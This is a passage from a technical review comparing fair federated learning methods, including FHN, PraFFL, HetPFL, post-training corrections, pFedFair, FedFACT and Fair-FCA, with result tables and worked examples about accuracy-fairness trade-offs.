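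FairFed's original tests used much more uneven data. In one example from Ezzeldin and colleagues, one client had records for 29,839 white people and 128 others from the Adult dataset, while another had records for 203 white people and 4,196 others. With data this uneven, FairFed reduced the average gap in true positive rates from 0.026 to 0.008 but lowered accuracy by about five points. When the groups were spread evenly across clients, it did no better than having each client reweight its own data. Carey and colleagues therefore tested FairFed under conditions where it had little chance to help.

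A mild split may also understate what a hypernetwork can do, because personalisation helps less when clients are alike. The results can't show how FHN would perform with a client that has very few women, or with clients whose base rates differ sharply. Only the test with new clients, described in the previous section, varied the label mix strongly, and it didn't compare FHN with other methods.

### From 10 clients to 100

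Carey and colleagues then tested whether FHN could handle more clients. They used Adult, gave half the clients demographic parity and the other half equalized odds, and ran each federation size five times. These are some of the results, with standard deviations over the five runs. The last column divides the fixed 5,000 rounds by the number of clients:

| Clients | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Parity gap | Turns per client |
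| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.780 ± 0.005 | 0.010 ± 0.013 | 0.020 ± 0.017 | 500 |
| 30 | 0.772 ± 0.003 | 0.023 ± 0.011 | 0.032 ± 0.019 | 167 |
| 50 | 0.773 ± 0.004 | 0.037 ± 0.022 | 0.021 ± 0.028 | 100 |
| 80 | 0.772 ± 0.002 | 0.073 ± 0.026 | 0.020 ± 0.017 | 63 |
| 100 | 0.774 ± 0.002 | 0.046 ± 0.021 | 0.045 ± 0.020 | 50 |

Accuracy barely changed as the federation grew, but the equalized-odds gap widened. Carey and colleagues report an average gap of 0.015 for federations of up to 30 clients and 0.051 for larger ones. The average more than tripled, and the larger figure is five times the tolerance of 0.01 that they set for Adult in the main experiment, though they consider the increase small and the resulting fairness acceptable. The demographic-parity gap shows less of a trend until the federation reaches 90 clients.

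The standard deviations for ten clients are 0.013 for the equalized-odds gap and 0.017 for the parity gap. In the main experiment on Adult with four clients, the average gaps of FHN and local-only training differed by only 0.005 and 0.006. If four-client runs vary by a similar amount, those differences are too small to show which method is fairer.

This experiment is easier than a real expansion because every client had roughly the same mix of people. Carey and colleagues dropped the split by employment and drew each client's records at random, with replacement, from the same training data. Each client had between 4,000 and 13,378 training records, no matter how many clients took part. With 100 clients, the same person's record would typically appear at many of them.

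In a real federation, dividing a fixed population among more clients leaves each with fewer records. When Zhang and colleagues tested LoGoFair, local fairness gaps rose slightly with the number of clients, which they attributed to each client having less data for estimating fairness. FHN's test largely avoids that problem, so the increase in its equalized-odds gap probably has a different cause.

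Shorter training is an obvious possible explanation, because fewer turns also gave each client's multipliers less time to respond to unfairness. The hypernetwork might instead have been unable to represent so many models well, but the experiment changed both the number of clients and the training per client, so it can't separate the two explanations. Repeating the test with 500 turns per client would require 50,000 rounds for 100 clients. At the reported speed of 22 minutes per 5,000 rounds, each run would take less than four hours.

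The experiment had no baselines at these sizes either. With at least 4,000 training records each, many clients could probably train a reasonable model alone, and FHN's accuracy of about 77% is only two points above the majority-class rate. The experiment shows that FHN can train 100 similar clients with mixed metrics without losing much accuracy. Finding out whether those clients gained anything by joining would require training each one alone on the same samples.

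## Hypernetworks that let a client set its own balance of accuracy and fairness

An FHN client has to set its tolerance before training, and it gets one model. If Calder's older nurses reject its tolerance of 0.10 and ask for 0.05, Calder has to train again. Another family of hypernetworks avoids this by taking a preference vector as input instead of an embedding that represents a client. The vector is a short list of numbers that sets the balance between accuracy and fairness, and the hypernetwork outputs the weights of a model with roughly that balance. A client can then adjust the balance after training by changing the numbers.

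### The Pareto front

Suppose Calder has four candidate models:

| Model | Error rate | Demographic-parity gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Calder would never choose C, because B makes fewer errors and has a smaller gap. B is said to dominate C. Nothing dominates A, B or D, so moving between them always trades accuracy against fairness. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no available model dominates. With a tolerance of 0.10, Calder would pick B, the most accurate model within the limit. With 0.05, it would pick D, which makes seven more errors per 100 applicants than B.

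Researchers often score a set of models by its hypervolume. With two measures, this is the area of outcomes that at least one model matches or beats, up to a reference point such as an error of 1 and a gap of 1. B alone covers (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.06) = 0.771, while A, B and D together cover 0.827. Removing A would lower the total by 0.026, removing D by 0.030 and removing B by only 0.004.

### One hypernetwork for every preference

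Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (*Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, 2020) trained hypernetworks of this kind on pooled data. At each step they drew a random preference vector r whose entries add up to one, generated a model θ = h(r; φ), measured its losses and updated φ. On the Adult dataset, one hypernetwork took 1.1 minutes to train, compared with 9 minutes for ten separate models, and its hypervolume was higher (0.658 against 0.628).

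That version minimises a weighted sum of the losses, r₁L₁ + r₂L₂, which can miss part of the front. Suppose B's gap were 0.10 instead of 0.06. B would still be on the front, but with equal weights it would score 0.140, while A and D would each score 0.135. More weight on errors favours A and more weight on the gap favours D, so no weighting selects B. Fixed multipliers failed in the same way in Ramirez and colleagues' toy problem.

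The two federated methods below use a different rule, the weighted Tchebycheff function:

minimise max( L₁/r₁, L₂/r₂ )

With r = (0.64, 0.36), A scores 0.33, B 0.28 and D 0.39, so this rule does select B.

However, dividing by r reverses the usual meaning of a weight. With the original table, r = (0.9, 0.1) selects D, the fairest model, and r = (0.1, 0.9) selects A, the most accurate. A manager who enters 0.9 for accuracy because it matters most would get the fairest model instead. Software built on these methods should swap the numbers or label them as the loss a client will accept.

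### What PraFFL shares and what stays with the client

Ye, Kou and Tang (2025), in *PraFFL*, brought preference vectors into fair federated learning. Each client's model has two parts. The first turns a record into a few numerical features, and all clients share it. The second turns those features into a prediction, and each client has its own small hypernetwork that generates this part from r. A round has four steps:

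1. The server sends the shared layers to some of the clients.
2. Each client generates its second part at r = (½, ½), holds it fixed and trains the shared layers for accuracy alone.
3. The client freezes the shared layers, draws random preference vectors and trains its hypernetwork with the Tchebycheff rule.
4. The client returns only the shared layers, and the server averages them.

The hypernetwork never leaves the client, so the server does not learn r. Training uses only the random vectors drawn in step 3, and the client chooses its real preference later, on its own machine. In FHN, the server generates each complete model and may be able to infer the client's metric from it. *Federated Multi-Objective Learning with Controlled Pareto Frontiers* (2025) gives up this privacy because its clients send their losses to the server, which uses them as preference vectors to search for a solution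 that suits every client.

To protect privacy, PraFFL trains each hypernetwork on only one client's records. The drawback is that clients share what they learn about features but not what they learn about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In contrast, FHN trains its hypernetwork on updates from all clients.

Ye and colleagues generated 1,001 models from each trained system. These are the two ends of the range on their four datasets, one of them artificial. The Bank dataset covers a bank's telephone marketing, with age as the sensitive attribute.

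| Dataset | Most accurate model: error, gap | Fairest model: error, gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 0.122, 0.371 | 0.433, 0.056 |
| COMPAS | 0.364, 0.149 | 0.473, 0.042 |
| Bank | 0.098, 0.019 | 0.104, 0.002 |
| Adult | 0.167, 0.101 | 0.285, 0.013 |

On Bank, there is hardly any trade-off between accuracy and fairness. On Adult, the fairest model is worse than predicting the lower income for everyone, which has an error of about 0.248 and no fairness gap. A client should discard any generated model that a constant prediction dominates.

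PraFFL serves every preference from one run, which saves time only if the client wants several models. Three runs on the Adult dataset took 4,593 minutes with PraFFL and 1,080 with the fastest alternative, so a client would need models for at least five preferences to save time.

Ye and colleagues also prove that minimising the Tchebycheff function can reach any point on the front. But their appendix uses a smoothed version, (1/γ) log( e^(γL₁/r₁) + e^(γL₂/r₂) ), with γ = 1. In the example where B's gap is 0.10, this version selects D at r = (0.64, 0.36), because it behaves much like a sum when losses are small. With γ = 20, it selects B again. Anyone reusing the method should check that the models cover the middle of the front.

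### Why clients' fronts differ

PraFFL samples preference vectors uniformly at every client. Ye and Tang (2025), who introduce HetPFL in *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, argue that uniform sampling wastes training when data are non-IID, because each client's Pareto front is in a different place.

Suppose two banks can predict repayment perfectly and have equal numbers of men and women. At the first, 60% of men and 30% of women would repay, so its front runs from no errors with a gap of 0.30 to an error rate of 0.15 with no gap. At the second, men and women would repay at the same rate, so the front is a single point with no errors and no gap.

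A preference vector is a direction, and the Tchebycheff rule selects the point where that direction meets the front. If the direction misses the front, the rule selects an end point instead. On Calder's front, which runs from A to D, every vector with r₁ below 0.56 leads to A and every vector with r₁ above 0.93 leads to D. Over 60% of uniform draws would therefore train the hypernetwork to produce A or D.

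### How HetPFL chooses which preferences to train on

Each HetPFL client draws its preference vectors from an adjustable Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for numbers that add up to one. At each step:

1. The client draws four vectors, generates a model from each and updates its hypernetwork with the Tchebycheff rule.
2. It calculates each model's hypervolume contribution, the amount by which the total would fall without that model.
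3. It adjusts the distribution so that vectors with large contributions become more likely.

The contribution has no usable gradient at some points, so step 3 estimates one from the sampled vectors. The shared layers are trained as in PraFFL.

The solutions that add the most hypervolume may not be the ones a client needs, though. In Calder's example, A and D each add at least about six times as much hypervolume as B, so the sampler would concentrate on the ends even though Calder wants B. Something similar may have happened on COMPAS, where the front split into two pieces. Ye and Tang report that HetPFL concentrated on the tails there and covered the middle less well than PraFFL. They used a reference point of (1, 1). Moving it to (0.26, 0.13) would make B the largest contributor for Calder, so a client that knows roughly which tolerance it needs could set the reference point to match.

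### Fusing the clients' hypernetworks

HetPFL has a second phase for federations that also want a front for their combined population. After the last round, clients send their hypernetworks to the server. There, a small network called FusionNet takes a preference vector and outputs a weight for each client, wₖ(r). The fused hypernetwork has the parameters:

β(r) = Σₖ wₖ(r) βₖ

Here βₖ stands for the parameters of client k's hypernetwork. If one client's hypernetwork is best at producing accurate models and another's at producing fair ones, the weights can shift between them as r changes.

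To train FusionNet, the server also needs the features that the shared layers compute for each client record, along with the record's true label. The fairness loss requires each person's sensitive attribute too, although Ye and Tang do not list it among the things clients send. They describe sending features instead of raw data as common practice for limiting privacy concerns, but clients still send a row of data for every person, which federated learning normally keeps at the client.

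The client's final choice of r stays private, but the server can now generate that client's model for any r. A client that only wants its own front can skip this phase because it already has its own hypernetwork.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Ye and Tang prove an upper bound on the squared distance between a client's hypernetwork parameters and the best possible ones. They assume that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum, and that the size of its gradients never exceeds a constant G. The losses of neural networks generally don't meet these assumptions, and the maximum in the Tchebycheff function has kinks, so it isn't smooth.

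Even under these assumptions, the theorem proves little. Most terms in its limit on the error shrink towards zero as training continues, which is why Ye and Tang describe the error as falling in proportion to 1/t after t rounds. But one term stays constant, and it is at least G²/s², where s measures how steeply the loss curves. The gradient of a strongly convex loss is at least s times the distance from the minimum, so if no gradient exceeds G, every hypernetwork, even an untrained one, is already within a squared distance of G²/s² of the minimum. The experiments provide better evidence, as hypervolume on validation data rose faster with HetPFL than with PraFFL on all four datasets.

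### Results against seven baselines

HetPFL's baselines include PraFFL, FairFed and LFT+FedAvg, which is the FedAvg with local constraints from FHN's experiments. LFT+Ensemble combines the predictions of locally trained fair models. AgnosticFair reweights training records, FedFB adjusts training in two levels, one for accuracy and one for fairness, and EquiFL adds a fairness term and a personal layer. These are the local hypervolumes, measured on clients' own data and averaged over three runs:

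| Method | Synthetic | COMPAS | Bank | Adult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFT+Ensemble | 0.425 | 0.514 | 0.890 | 0.760 |
| LFT+FedAvg | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.891 | 0.765 |
| AgnosticFair | 0.492 | 0.499 | 0.887 | 0.780 |
| FairFed | 0.339 | 0.418 | 0.889 | 0.267 |
| FedFB | 0.567 | 0.505 | 0.893 | 0.759 |
| EquiFL | 0.642 | 0.564 | 0.892 | 0.761 |
| PraFFL | 0.800 | 0.599 | 0.901 | 0.766 |
| HetPFL | 0.830 | 0.623 | 0.904 | 0.783 |

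The global hypervolumes, measured on the clients' combined data, were:

| Method | Synthetic | COMPAS | Bank | Adult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFT+Ensemble | 0.479 | 0.555 | 0.881 | 0.764 |
| LFT+FedAvg | 0.468 | 0.514 | 0.138 | 0.501 |
| AgnosticFair | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.880 | 0.783 |
| FairFed | 0.367 | 0.434 | 0.878 | 0.270 |
| FedFB | 0.608 | 0.517 | 0.883 | 0.763 |
| EquiFL | 0.604 | 0.526 | 0.882 | 0.764 |
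| PraFFL | 0.716 | 0.613 | 0.895 | 0.750 |
| HetPFL | 0.827 | 0.626 | 0.898 | 0.846 |

HetPFL had the highest score in every column of both tables. Averaged over the datasets, it beat PraFFL by about 0.02 locally and 0.06 globally.

The comparison with the other six methods is less informative because PraFFL and HetPFL each supplied 1,000 models, while the others appear to have supplied one each, and adding models can raise the hypervolume. Calder's best single model had a hypervolume of 0.771 and its set of three had 0.827, although no individual model had improved.

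A constant prediction also does well on this measure, so the scores are less impressive than they look. On Adult it would score about 0.752, only 0.031 below HetPFL's local result. AgnosticFair came within 0.003 of HetPFL there. FairFed's score of 0.267 is so far below a constant prediction's that its training probably failed or used unsuitable settings.

Ye and Tang also switched off each component in turn. Adaptive sampling raised local hypervolume on all four datasets, by 0.003 to 0.030. Fusion raised global hypervolume on Adult from 0.750 to 0.846. But on COMPAS, adding adaptive sampling to fusion lowered global hypervolume from 0.639 to 0.626.

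On the synthetic data, HetPFL's local lead over PraFFL was smaller with the most uneven split (0.006) than with the most even one (0.021). If adaptive sampling works because clients' fronts differ, it should instead help most when their data differ most. HetPFL's global lead did follow that pattern, at 0.113 with the most uneven split and 0.049 with the most even one.

The main experiments had only two or three clients per dataset, but HetPFL kept its advantage with more. With 300 clients, it scored 0.848 locally and 0.813 globally, compared with PraFFL's 0.789 and 0.621. But the synthetic dataset has only 5,000 records, so if Ye and Tang divided it among 300 clients, each had about 17 records, too few to measure a fairness gap.

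### How much fairness, or which metric

These methods vary how much fairness a client gets, while FHN varies which metric it enforces:

| | FHN | PraFFL | HetPFL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypernetwork's input | Client embedding | Preference vector | Preference vector |
| Location of hypernetwork | Server | Each client | Each client, then also the server |
| What a client chooses | Metric and tolerance, before training | Balance, after training | Balance, after training |
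| Metrics tested | Demographic parity and equalized odds | Demographic parity | Demographic parity |

A client's preference vector r sets the balance between accuracy and fairness, but it doesn't limit the gap between groups to a fixed size. HetPFL's fairness loss is the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the model's score. With two groups, this equals the difference in their average scores times the product of their shares of the data. A difference of 0.12 gives a loss of 0.030 if the groups are equal in size, but 0.011 if one group makes up 10% of the data. The same r can therefore lead to different gaps at different clients. A client with a fixed limit on the gap should generate models for many values of r, measure the gap of each and keep the most accurate one that meets the limit.

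As printed, HetPFL's covariance loss is negative when the bias runs against the group coded as 1, so the Tchebycheff rule ignores that bias. PraFFL's printed loss squares each record's term. If the code averages those squares, the loss is above zero even for a model that gives both groups the same average score. Averaging the terms before squaring would fix both problems.

Clients in PraFFL could probably use different fairness metrics from one another, although Ye and colleagues did not test this. PraFFL trains the shared layers only for accuracy, and everything that involves the fairness loss stays with the client. Ribera could replace the covariance among all applicants with one among qualified applicants and another among unqualified ones, without any change to the server.

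Navon and colleagues have already used such a preference vector in their fairness experiments, with one entry each for accuracy, fairness in false positives and fairness in false negatives. The last two together make up equalized odds. Matching the requested balance is harder with three objectives. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, the version of their method that matched more closely scored 0.70 on the Adult dataset but only 0.36 on Default, another standard dataset.

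HetPFL's fusion phase would not work as it stands if clients used different fairness metrics, because the same r would refer to demographic parity at one client and equalized odds at another. The federation would need a separate FusionNet for each metric.

A client that wants only a few points on the accuracy-fairness curve may not need a preference hypernetwork. Zhang and colleagues traced these curves for both metrics by varying FedFACT's fairness limits.

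### Combining the two approaches

No method in these papers lets clients both choose their fairness metric and set their balance of accuracy and fairness after training. The two designs below are inferences from how the methods work.

The simpler approach extends PraFFL. Each client trains its private hypernetwork with its own fairness metric, and the clients share only the feature layers. This keeps the metric and the preference away from the server. But a client with few records has to learn its whole trade-off curve from them.

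The other extends FHN by giving the server's hypernetwork two inputs, θᵢ = h(vᵢ, cᵢ; φ), where vᵢ is the client's embedding and cᵢ its tolerance. The embedding would capture the metric, and clients would still learn from each other's updates. Using the tolerance instead of r would suit clients with legal limits. This design would need three changes to FHN:

- **Multipliers for each tolerance.** A multiplier that is high enough for a tolerance of 0.10 may be too low for 0.02, so a client would keep a separate set for each tolerance it trains on.
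- **More training.** In FHN's test with 100 clients, each had about 50 turns. Divided among ten tolerances, that would leave five turns for each.
- **A way to hide the choice.** The server has to know cᵢ to generate the model. A client could request models for all ten tolerances and choose one privately.

A fair test would assign demographic parity to half the clients and equalized odds to the other half, and compare both designs with separate FHN runs for each tolerance, using the same total training. It should report how many clients meet their tolerance and at what accuracy, because models that a client may not be allowed to use still count toward hypervolume. Each client would need records not used for validation for the final measurement, because the best of 1,000 models on one validation set will tend to look fairer than it is.

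## Other ways to give each client its own fair model

Northfield, Ribera and Calder could get different models without a hypernetwork. They could train one shared model purely for accuracy, then each correct their own copy. They could also tie a fair local model to a shared one (pFedFair), calculate the most accurate decisions that their fairness limits allow (FedFACT), or split into clusters that each train a model together (Fair-FCA).

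The main experiments on all of these methods used the same fairness metric for every client, so a federation has to judge from how each method works whether its clients could use different metrics.

### Correcting a shared model after training

Zhou and Goel trained a shared model with ordinary FedAvg and no fairness constraint. Each client then corrected its copy with its own records. They tested two kinds of correction.

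Output post-processing keeps the model and overturns some of its decisions at random. For each group, the client chooses p₁, the probability of approving someone the model approved, and p₀, the probability of approving someone the model refused. The group's corrected error rates are:

new TPR = p₁ × TPR + p₀ × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = p₁ × FPR + p₀ × (1 − FPR)

With two groups, the client has four probabilities to choose. The corrected rates and the expected number of errors are all linear in these probabilities, so the client can use linear programming to quickly find the fair choice with the fewest expected errors.

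The lender in the first section had a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in group A, and 0.65 and 0.10 in group B. The best correction refuses 15.4% of the group A applicants the model approved and approves 7.7% of the group B applicants the model refused. Both groups then have a TPR of 0.677 and an FPR of 0.169, and accuracy falls from 80% to 75.4%.

Much of this equality comes from making outcomes worse for group A. Out of every 100 applicants in that group, the lender refuses about nine it would previously have approved, and about seven of those nine would have repaid. It picks the nine at random, which is as hard to defend as a random mix of classifiers. It also has to know each applicant's group when it decides. Northfield's lawyers would have to approve such a rule, because it openly treats men and women differently.

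Zhou and Goel require the groups' rates to be exactly equal on the training records. A client that tolerates some difference could replace the equations with inequalities and overturn fewer decisions. With a tolerance of 0.05 on each rate, the lender's accuracy would be 77.2%. A client that wanted demographic parity could use the same linear program with a constraint on approval rates. Approving 35% of the refused applicants in group B would then reduce the lender's accuracy the least, to 72.9%.

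In the other correction, the client freezes all but the last layer of the network and fine-tunes that layer on a weighted prediction loss plus the differences in TPR and FPR between groups. It has to find a good weight by trial and error. Both groups use the same corrected network, so the client doesn't need to know an applicant's group unless the network takes it as an input.

Clients make either correction after federated training has ended, so one client's choice of metric, attribute or tolerance can't affect another client's model and is never sent to the server. A client whose legal duties change can also make a new correction without involving the federation.

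### How well the corrections worked

Zhou and Goel tested the corrections on four datasets, each divided among four clients:

- **COMPAS**, with 5,278 defendants and race as the sensitive attribute.
- **Adult**, with 44,993 census records and sex as the sensitive attribute.
- **PTB-XL**, with 15,766 electrocardiograms (ECGs). The task is to recognise a normal ECG, and the groups are patients over 60 and everyone else.
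- **NIH Chest X-Ray**, with 73,669 images. The task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and the sensitive attribute is sex.

They divided the records by a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5, 5 or 500, where a lower number makes the clients more different. Every client used equalized odds, and the gap was the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. Each cell below gives accuracy and then the gap, averaged over clients at the most uneven setting, 0.5. For the two medical datasets, accuracy means balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

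| Dataset | FedAvg | FairFed | Post-processing | Last-layer fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 0.670, 0.418 | 0.674, 0.378 | 0.610, 0.088 | Not in this comparison |
| Adult | 0.847, 0.193 | 0.833, 0.158 | 0.821, 0.060 | Not in this comparison |
| ECG | 0.790, 0.342 | 0.780, 0.308 | 0.684, 0.044 | 0.803, 0.299 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.846, 0.061 | 0.840, 0.031 | 0.844, 0.039 | 0.850, 0.037 |

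Post-processing made by far the largest difference on the first three datasets, but its effect on accuracy varied. On Adult, it removed more than two-thirds of the gap and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. On COMPAS, it lowered accuracy by six points, a large drop for a model that was only 67% accurate. Always predicting that a defendant would not reoffend would be 53% accurate, so the model lost over 40% of its advantage over that constant prediction. At one client, accuracy fell to 53.2%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

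The ranking changed on the chest X-rays, where FairFed had the smallest average gap at all three settings. With the most even split, its gap was 0.024, compared with 0.049 for post-processing and 0.061 for fine-tuning. Zhou and Goel suggest that FedAvg's gap was already so small that the corrections had little left to reduce, and that some groups had too few records. FedAvg's gap may have been small because, by their counts, the base rate is 18% for both sexes. On the ECG data, where FedAvg's gap was more than five times as large, 56% of younger patients but only 23% of older ones had a normal ECG.

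Because those base rates differ, results for equalized odds don't carry over to demographic parity. After post-processing on the ECG data, TPR − FPR was about 0.37. Even if error rates were exactly equal, base rates 0.34 apart would then leave a demographic-parity gap of about 0.12. A client that wanted parity would have to change a different set of decisions, and Zhou and Goel did not measure how that would affect performance.

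Fine-tuning improved balanced accuracy on the ECG data but removed only an eighth of the gap, and at one client the gap grew from 0.369 to 0.407. Most of the benefit may have come from adapting the model to local data. Fine-tuning the last layer without a fairness term would have tested this, but Zhou and Goel don't report such a run.

In a separate COMPAS test with a two-layer network and data split very unevenly across clients, fine-tuning brought the fairness gap close to zero and raised accuracy. However, at a client whose data mostly has one label, a model that predicts the same label for everyone could achieve both results.

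Some failures also don't show up in the averages. On Adult with the most uneven split, post-processing left one client with a gap of 0.214, although the average was 0.060. On the X-rays with the most even split, one client's gap was 0.098 both before and after post-processing. The linear program equalizes the rates only on training records, which is a risk for a client like Ribera with a small labelled sample.

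Zhou and Goel regard these corrections as partial remedies that depend on the quality of the shared model, and they did not compare them with FHN. But each correction is independent of the others, so mixing metrics could not make a client's result worse, which is a stronger assurance than FHN offers.

### pFedFair: keeping a fair local model close to a shared one

Correcting a model after training gives the client only a limited ability to change it. In pFedFair, each client instead trains a complete fair model of its own, with a penalty for moving away from a shared model that learns from everyone. Lei and colleagues minimise this sum, averaged over clients:

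lossᵢ(θ) + b × [ lossᵢ(θᵢ) + e × unfairnessᵢ(θᵢ) + (d/2) × ‖θᵢ − θ‖² ]

Here θ is the shared model and θᵢ is client i's own model. The first term trains the shared model for accuracy only. The terms in brackets train each client's model to be accurate and fair on that client's data while staying close to θ. The settings b, e and d (λ, η and γ in the paper) control the weight of the local models, the fairness penalty and the pull towards the shared model, respectively.

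For example, suppose a model has one weight, the shared value is 2, and the client's loss and fairness penalty together equal (θᵢ − 1)². With d = 0, the client's weight is 1, the same as if it trained alone. With d = 2 the weight is 1.5, and with d = 18 it is 1.9. A client with few records should benefit from a larger d, because its own data are less reliable.

As discussed in the section on shared models, the same unconstrained classifier can be the most accurate for every client even when the clients need different fair classifiers. In a federation where this is true, only the fairness adjustment has to be specific to each client, which is the reason for this design.

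The formula above is a better guide to implementing pFedFair than the published pseudocode, which omits the fairness term from the step that finds the client's model. As written, that step would personalise the model without penalising unfairness. The paper's list of settings also uses γ for the strength of the fairness penalty, so the strength of the pull is unclear.

Lei and colleagues tested demographic parity on Adult with five clients. The first had 2,000 men and 400 women, and the others had the reverse. On COMPAS, the first client had 600 white defendants and 100 others, and again the other clients had the reverse. They measured disparity by adding the difference in positive predictions to the difference in negative ones, which for yes-or-no decisions is twice the demographic-parity gap. These are plain means over the five clients:

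| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult disparity | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS disparity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg, no fairness penalty | 86.8% | 0.250 | 67.3% | 0.295 |
| Local-only training with the penalty | 84.7% | 0.032 | 64.6% | 0.075 |
| FedAvg with the penalty | 85.4% | 0.072 | 65.5% | 0.134 |
| pFedFair | 86.3% | 0.024 | 66.7% | 0.061 |

pFedFair was more accurate than local-only training at all ten clients and had a smaller disparity at nine of them. That is a better result against local-only training than FHN achieved on Adult.

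However, pFedFair's lead on Adult comes mostly from one client. In Zhou and Goel's version of the dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. If Lei and colleagues' samples are similar, predicting the lower income for everyone would be about 86% accurate at the four mostly female clients and about 72% accurate at the mostly male client, with no disparity. pFedFair averaged 86.7% at the mostly female clients, only about a point more than this baseline. At the mostly male client, it reached 84.7% with a disparity of 0.031, while local-only training reached 81.9% with a disparity of 0.037.

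The same calculation casts doubt on the results for larger federations. With 50 clients, pFedFair averaged 84.4% accuracy and local-only training averaged 75.0%, with similar disparities (0.043 and 0.036). But constant predictions would average about 82%, so local-only training did worse than using no model at all. Small samples may explain part of this, but the training settings were probably also unsuitable, and better ones could shrink pFedFair's nine-point lead.

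The formula would let each client use its own measure of unfairness, so Northfield could penalise differences in selection rates and Ribera differences in error rates. Unlike a correction after training, one client's choice could affect the others, because the shared model is pulled towards every client's fair model, with a weight of b = 0.4 in the experiments. If Ribera changed its measure, the shared model that guides Northfield's training would change slightly. A smaller b would reduce this effect. Lei and colleagues tested only demographic parity, so their results don't show how large the effect would be.

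pFedFair can also be cheap to run on images. Lei and colleagues use a large pretrained network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then train only one linear layer on top. That layer has about 800 weights, compared with 11.7 million in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, so clients have very little to send.

### FedFACT: the most accurate decisions within local and global limits

The methods described so far deal only with each client's own population. Zhang and colleagues designed FedFACT to enforce a global fairness limit as well as local ones. One version works during training, and another adjusts a finished model.

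The training version extends the multiplier method of Agarwal and colleagues to a federation. Each client has its own multipliers for its local limits, and the server holds one set for the global limit. In each round:

1. The client averages the predicted probabilities of two networks, one shared and one private. It gives more weight to whichever fits its data better.
2. It measures its fairness gaps and updates its local multipliers.
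3. It trains both networks with a cost for each kind of decision that depends on the local and global multipliers.
4. It sends the server the change in its shared network and its contribution to the global gap. The server averages the networks and updates the global multipliers.

In theory, the final model is an average of the classifiers from all rounds, as in Agarwal and colleagues' game. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last few classifiers, or even just the last one, gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness.

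The second version starts from a trained model's probabilities and adds a group-specific bonus or penalty before choosing the label with the highest score. For demographic parity with yes-or-no decisions, this amounts to a separate threshold for each group at each client. Suppose a client subtracts 0.1 from every man's approval score and adds 0.1 to every woman's. A man with approval probability p is then approved if p − 0.1 > 1 − p, so he needs a probability above 0.55, while a woman needs one above 0.45.

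These thresholds affect the applicants closest to the borderline, whereas Zhou and Goel's post-processing overturns decisions at random. Finding the bonuses is also a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. FHN's training has no such guarantee. But the guarantee covers only adjusting a given model's probabilities, so it can't make up for a poor model.

The adjustment needs no true labels for demographic parity, because the client can count how many people in each group pass a threshold. For equalized odds, it also needs the base rates, and it estimates error rates from the model's probabilities. If the model systematically underrates qualified women, those estimates will be wrong and the adjusted decisions may still be unfair, so a client should check them on labelled records.

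Zhang and colleagues used two clients for COMPAS and five for Adult. All clients used demographic parity, with every limit set to 0.01. The table shows averages over five runs with an uneven split of the data. "Cost" is their name for an earlier method that also balances local and global fairness.

| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult global gap | Adult largest local gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS global gap | COMPAS largest local gap |
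| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 84.5% | 0.177 | 0.231 | 69.7% | 0.277 | 0.359 |
| FairFed | 80.7% | 0.098 | 0.143 | 59.4% | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| PraFFL | 81.0% | 0.059 | 0.076 | 59.9% | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Cost | 81.1% | 0.026 | 0.059 | 64.5% | 0.059 | 0.094 |
| FedFACT during training | 82.0% | 0.001 | 0.040 | 61.2% | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| FedFACT after training | 82.7% | 0.013 | 0.027 | 67.3% | 0.014 | 0.064 |

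Adjusting the finished model worked best overall. On COMPAS, it was six points more accurate than the training version and had smaller gaps. Part of the reason may be that, unlike the training version, it uses the sensitive attribute to make predictions. For a client that isn't allowed to use the attribute, the training version's results are the relevant ones, and on COMPAS that version was less accurate than Cost.

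Even the better version exceeded its local limit of 0.01, with a gap nearly three times the limit on Adult and more than six times the limit on COMPAS. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to finite samples. These gaps measure each group's distance from the overall rate, so the difference between two groups can be up to twice as large.

The FedFACT paper presents its method as a way to control the balance between accuracy and fairness, and the global limit did work that way on COMPAS. In the version that adjusts a finished model, loosening the global and local limits from zero to 0.04 raised the global gap from 0.014 to 0.065 and accuracy by 0.7 points. But the largest local gap hardly changed, going from 0.064 to 0.060, so a client in this test could not have used its local limit to set its own level of fairness.

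FedFACT's formulas give each client its own list of local constraints, so one client could enforce demographic parity and another equalized odds. The global limit has to use a single metric for everyone, and it could conflict with a client's local metric if base rates differ. The main experiments give all clients the same metric and tolerance, so they don't test mixed local metrics or this conflict.

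If a federation has no global limit, clients can adjust their finished models without the server. This would give them the same independence as Zhou and Goel's corrections, but their decisions would depend on thresholds instead of chance.

### Fair-FCA: choosing a cluster that suits the client

A federation could also train a few models and let each client pick one. *Friends in Unexpected Places* (Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh, 2024) proposes one such method, Fair-FCA. It builds on IFCA, an earlier method that clusters clients with similar data.

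In each round, the server sends every client all K cluster models. The client measures each model's loss and fairness gap on its own data and chooses the one with the lowest value of:

γ × loss + (1 − γ) × fairness gap

Each client trains its chosen model for a few steps and returns it, and the server averages the models within each cluster. When choosing a model, the client considers only the loss if γ = 1, which makes the method the same as IFCA, and only fairness if γ = 0.

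Suppose Northfield can choose between a model with a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.12, and another with a loss of 0.45 and a gap of 0.02. With γ = 0.5, they score 0.26 and 0.235, so it chooses the fairer one. It would switch to the more accurate one if γ were above two-thirds.

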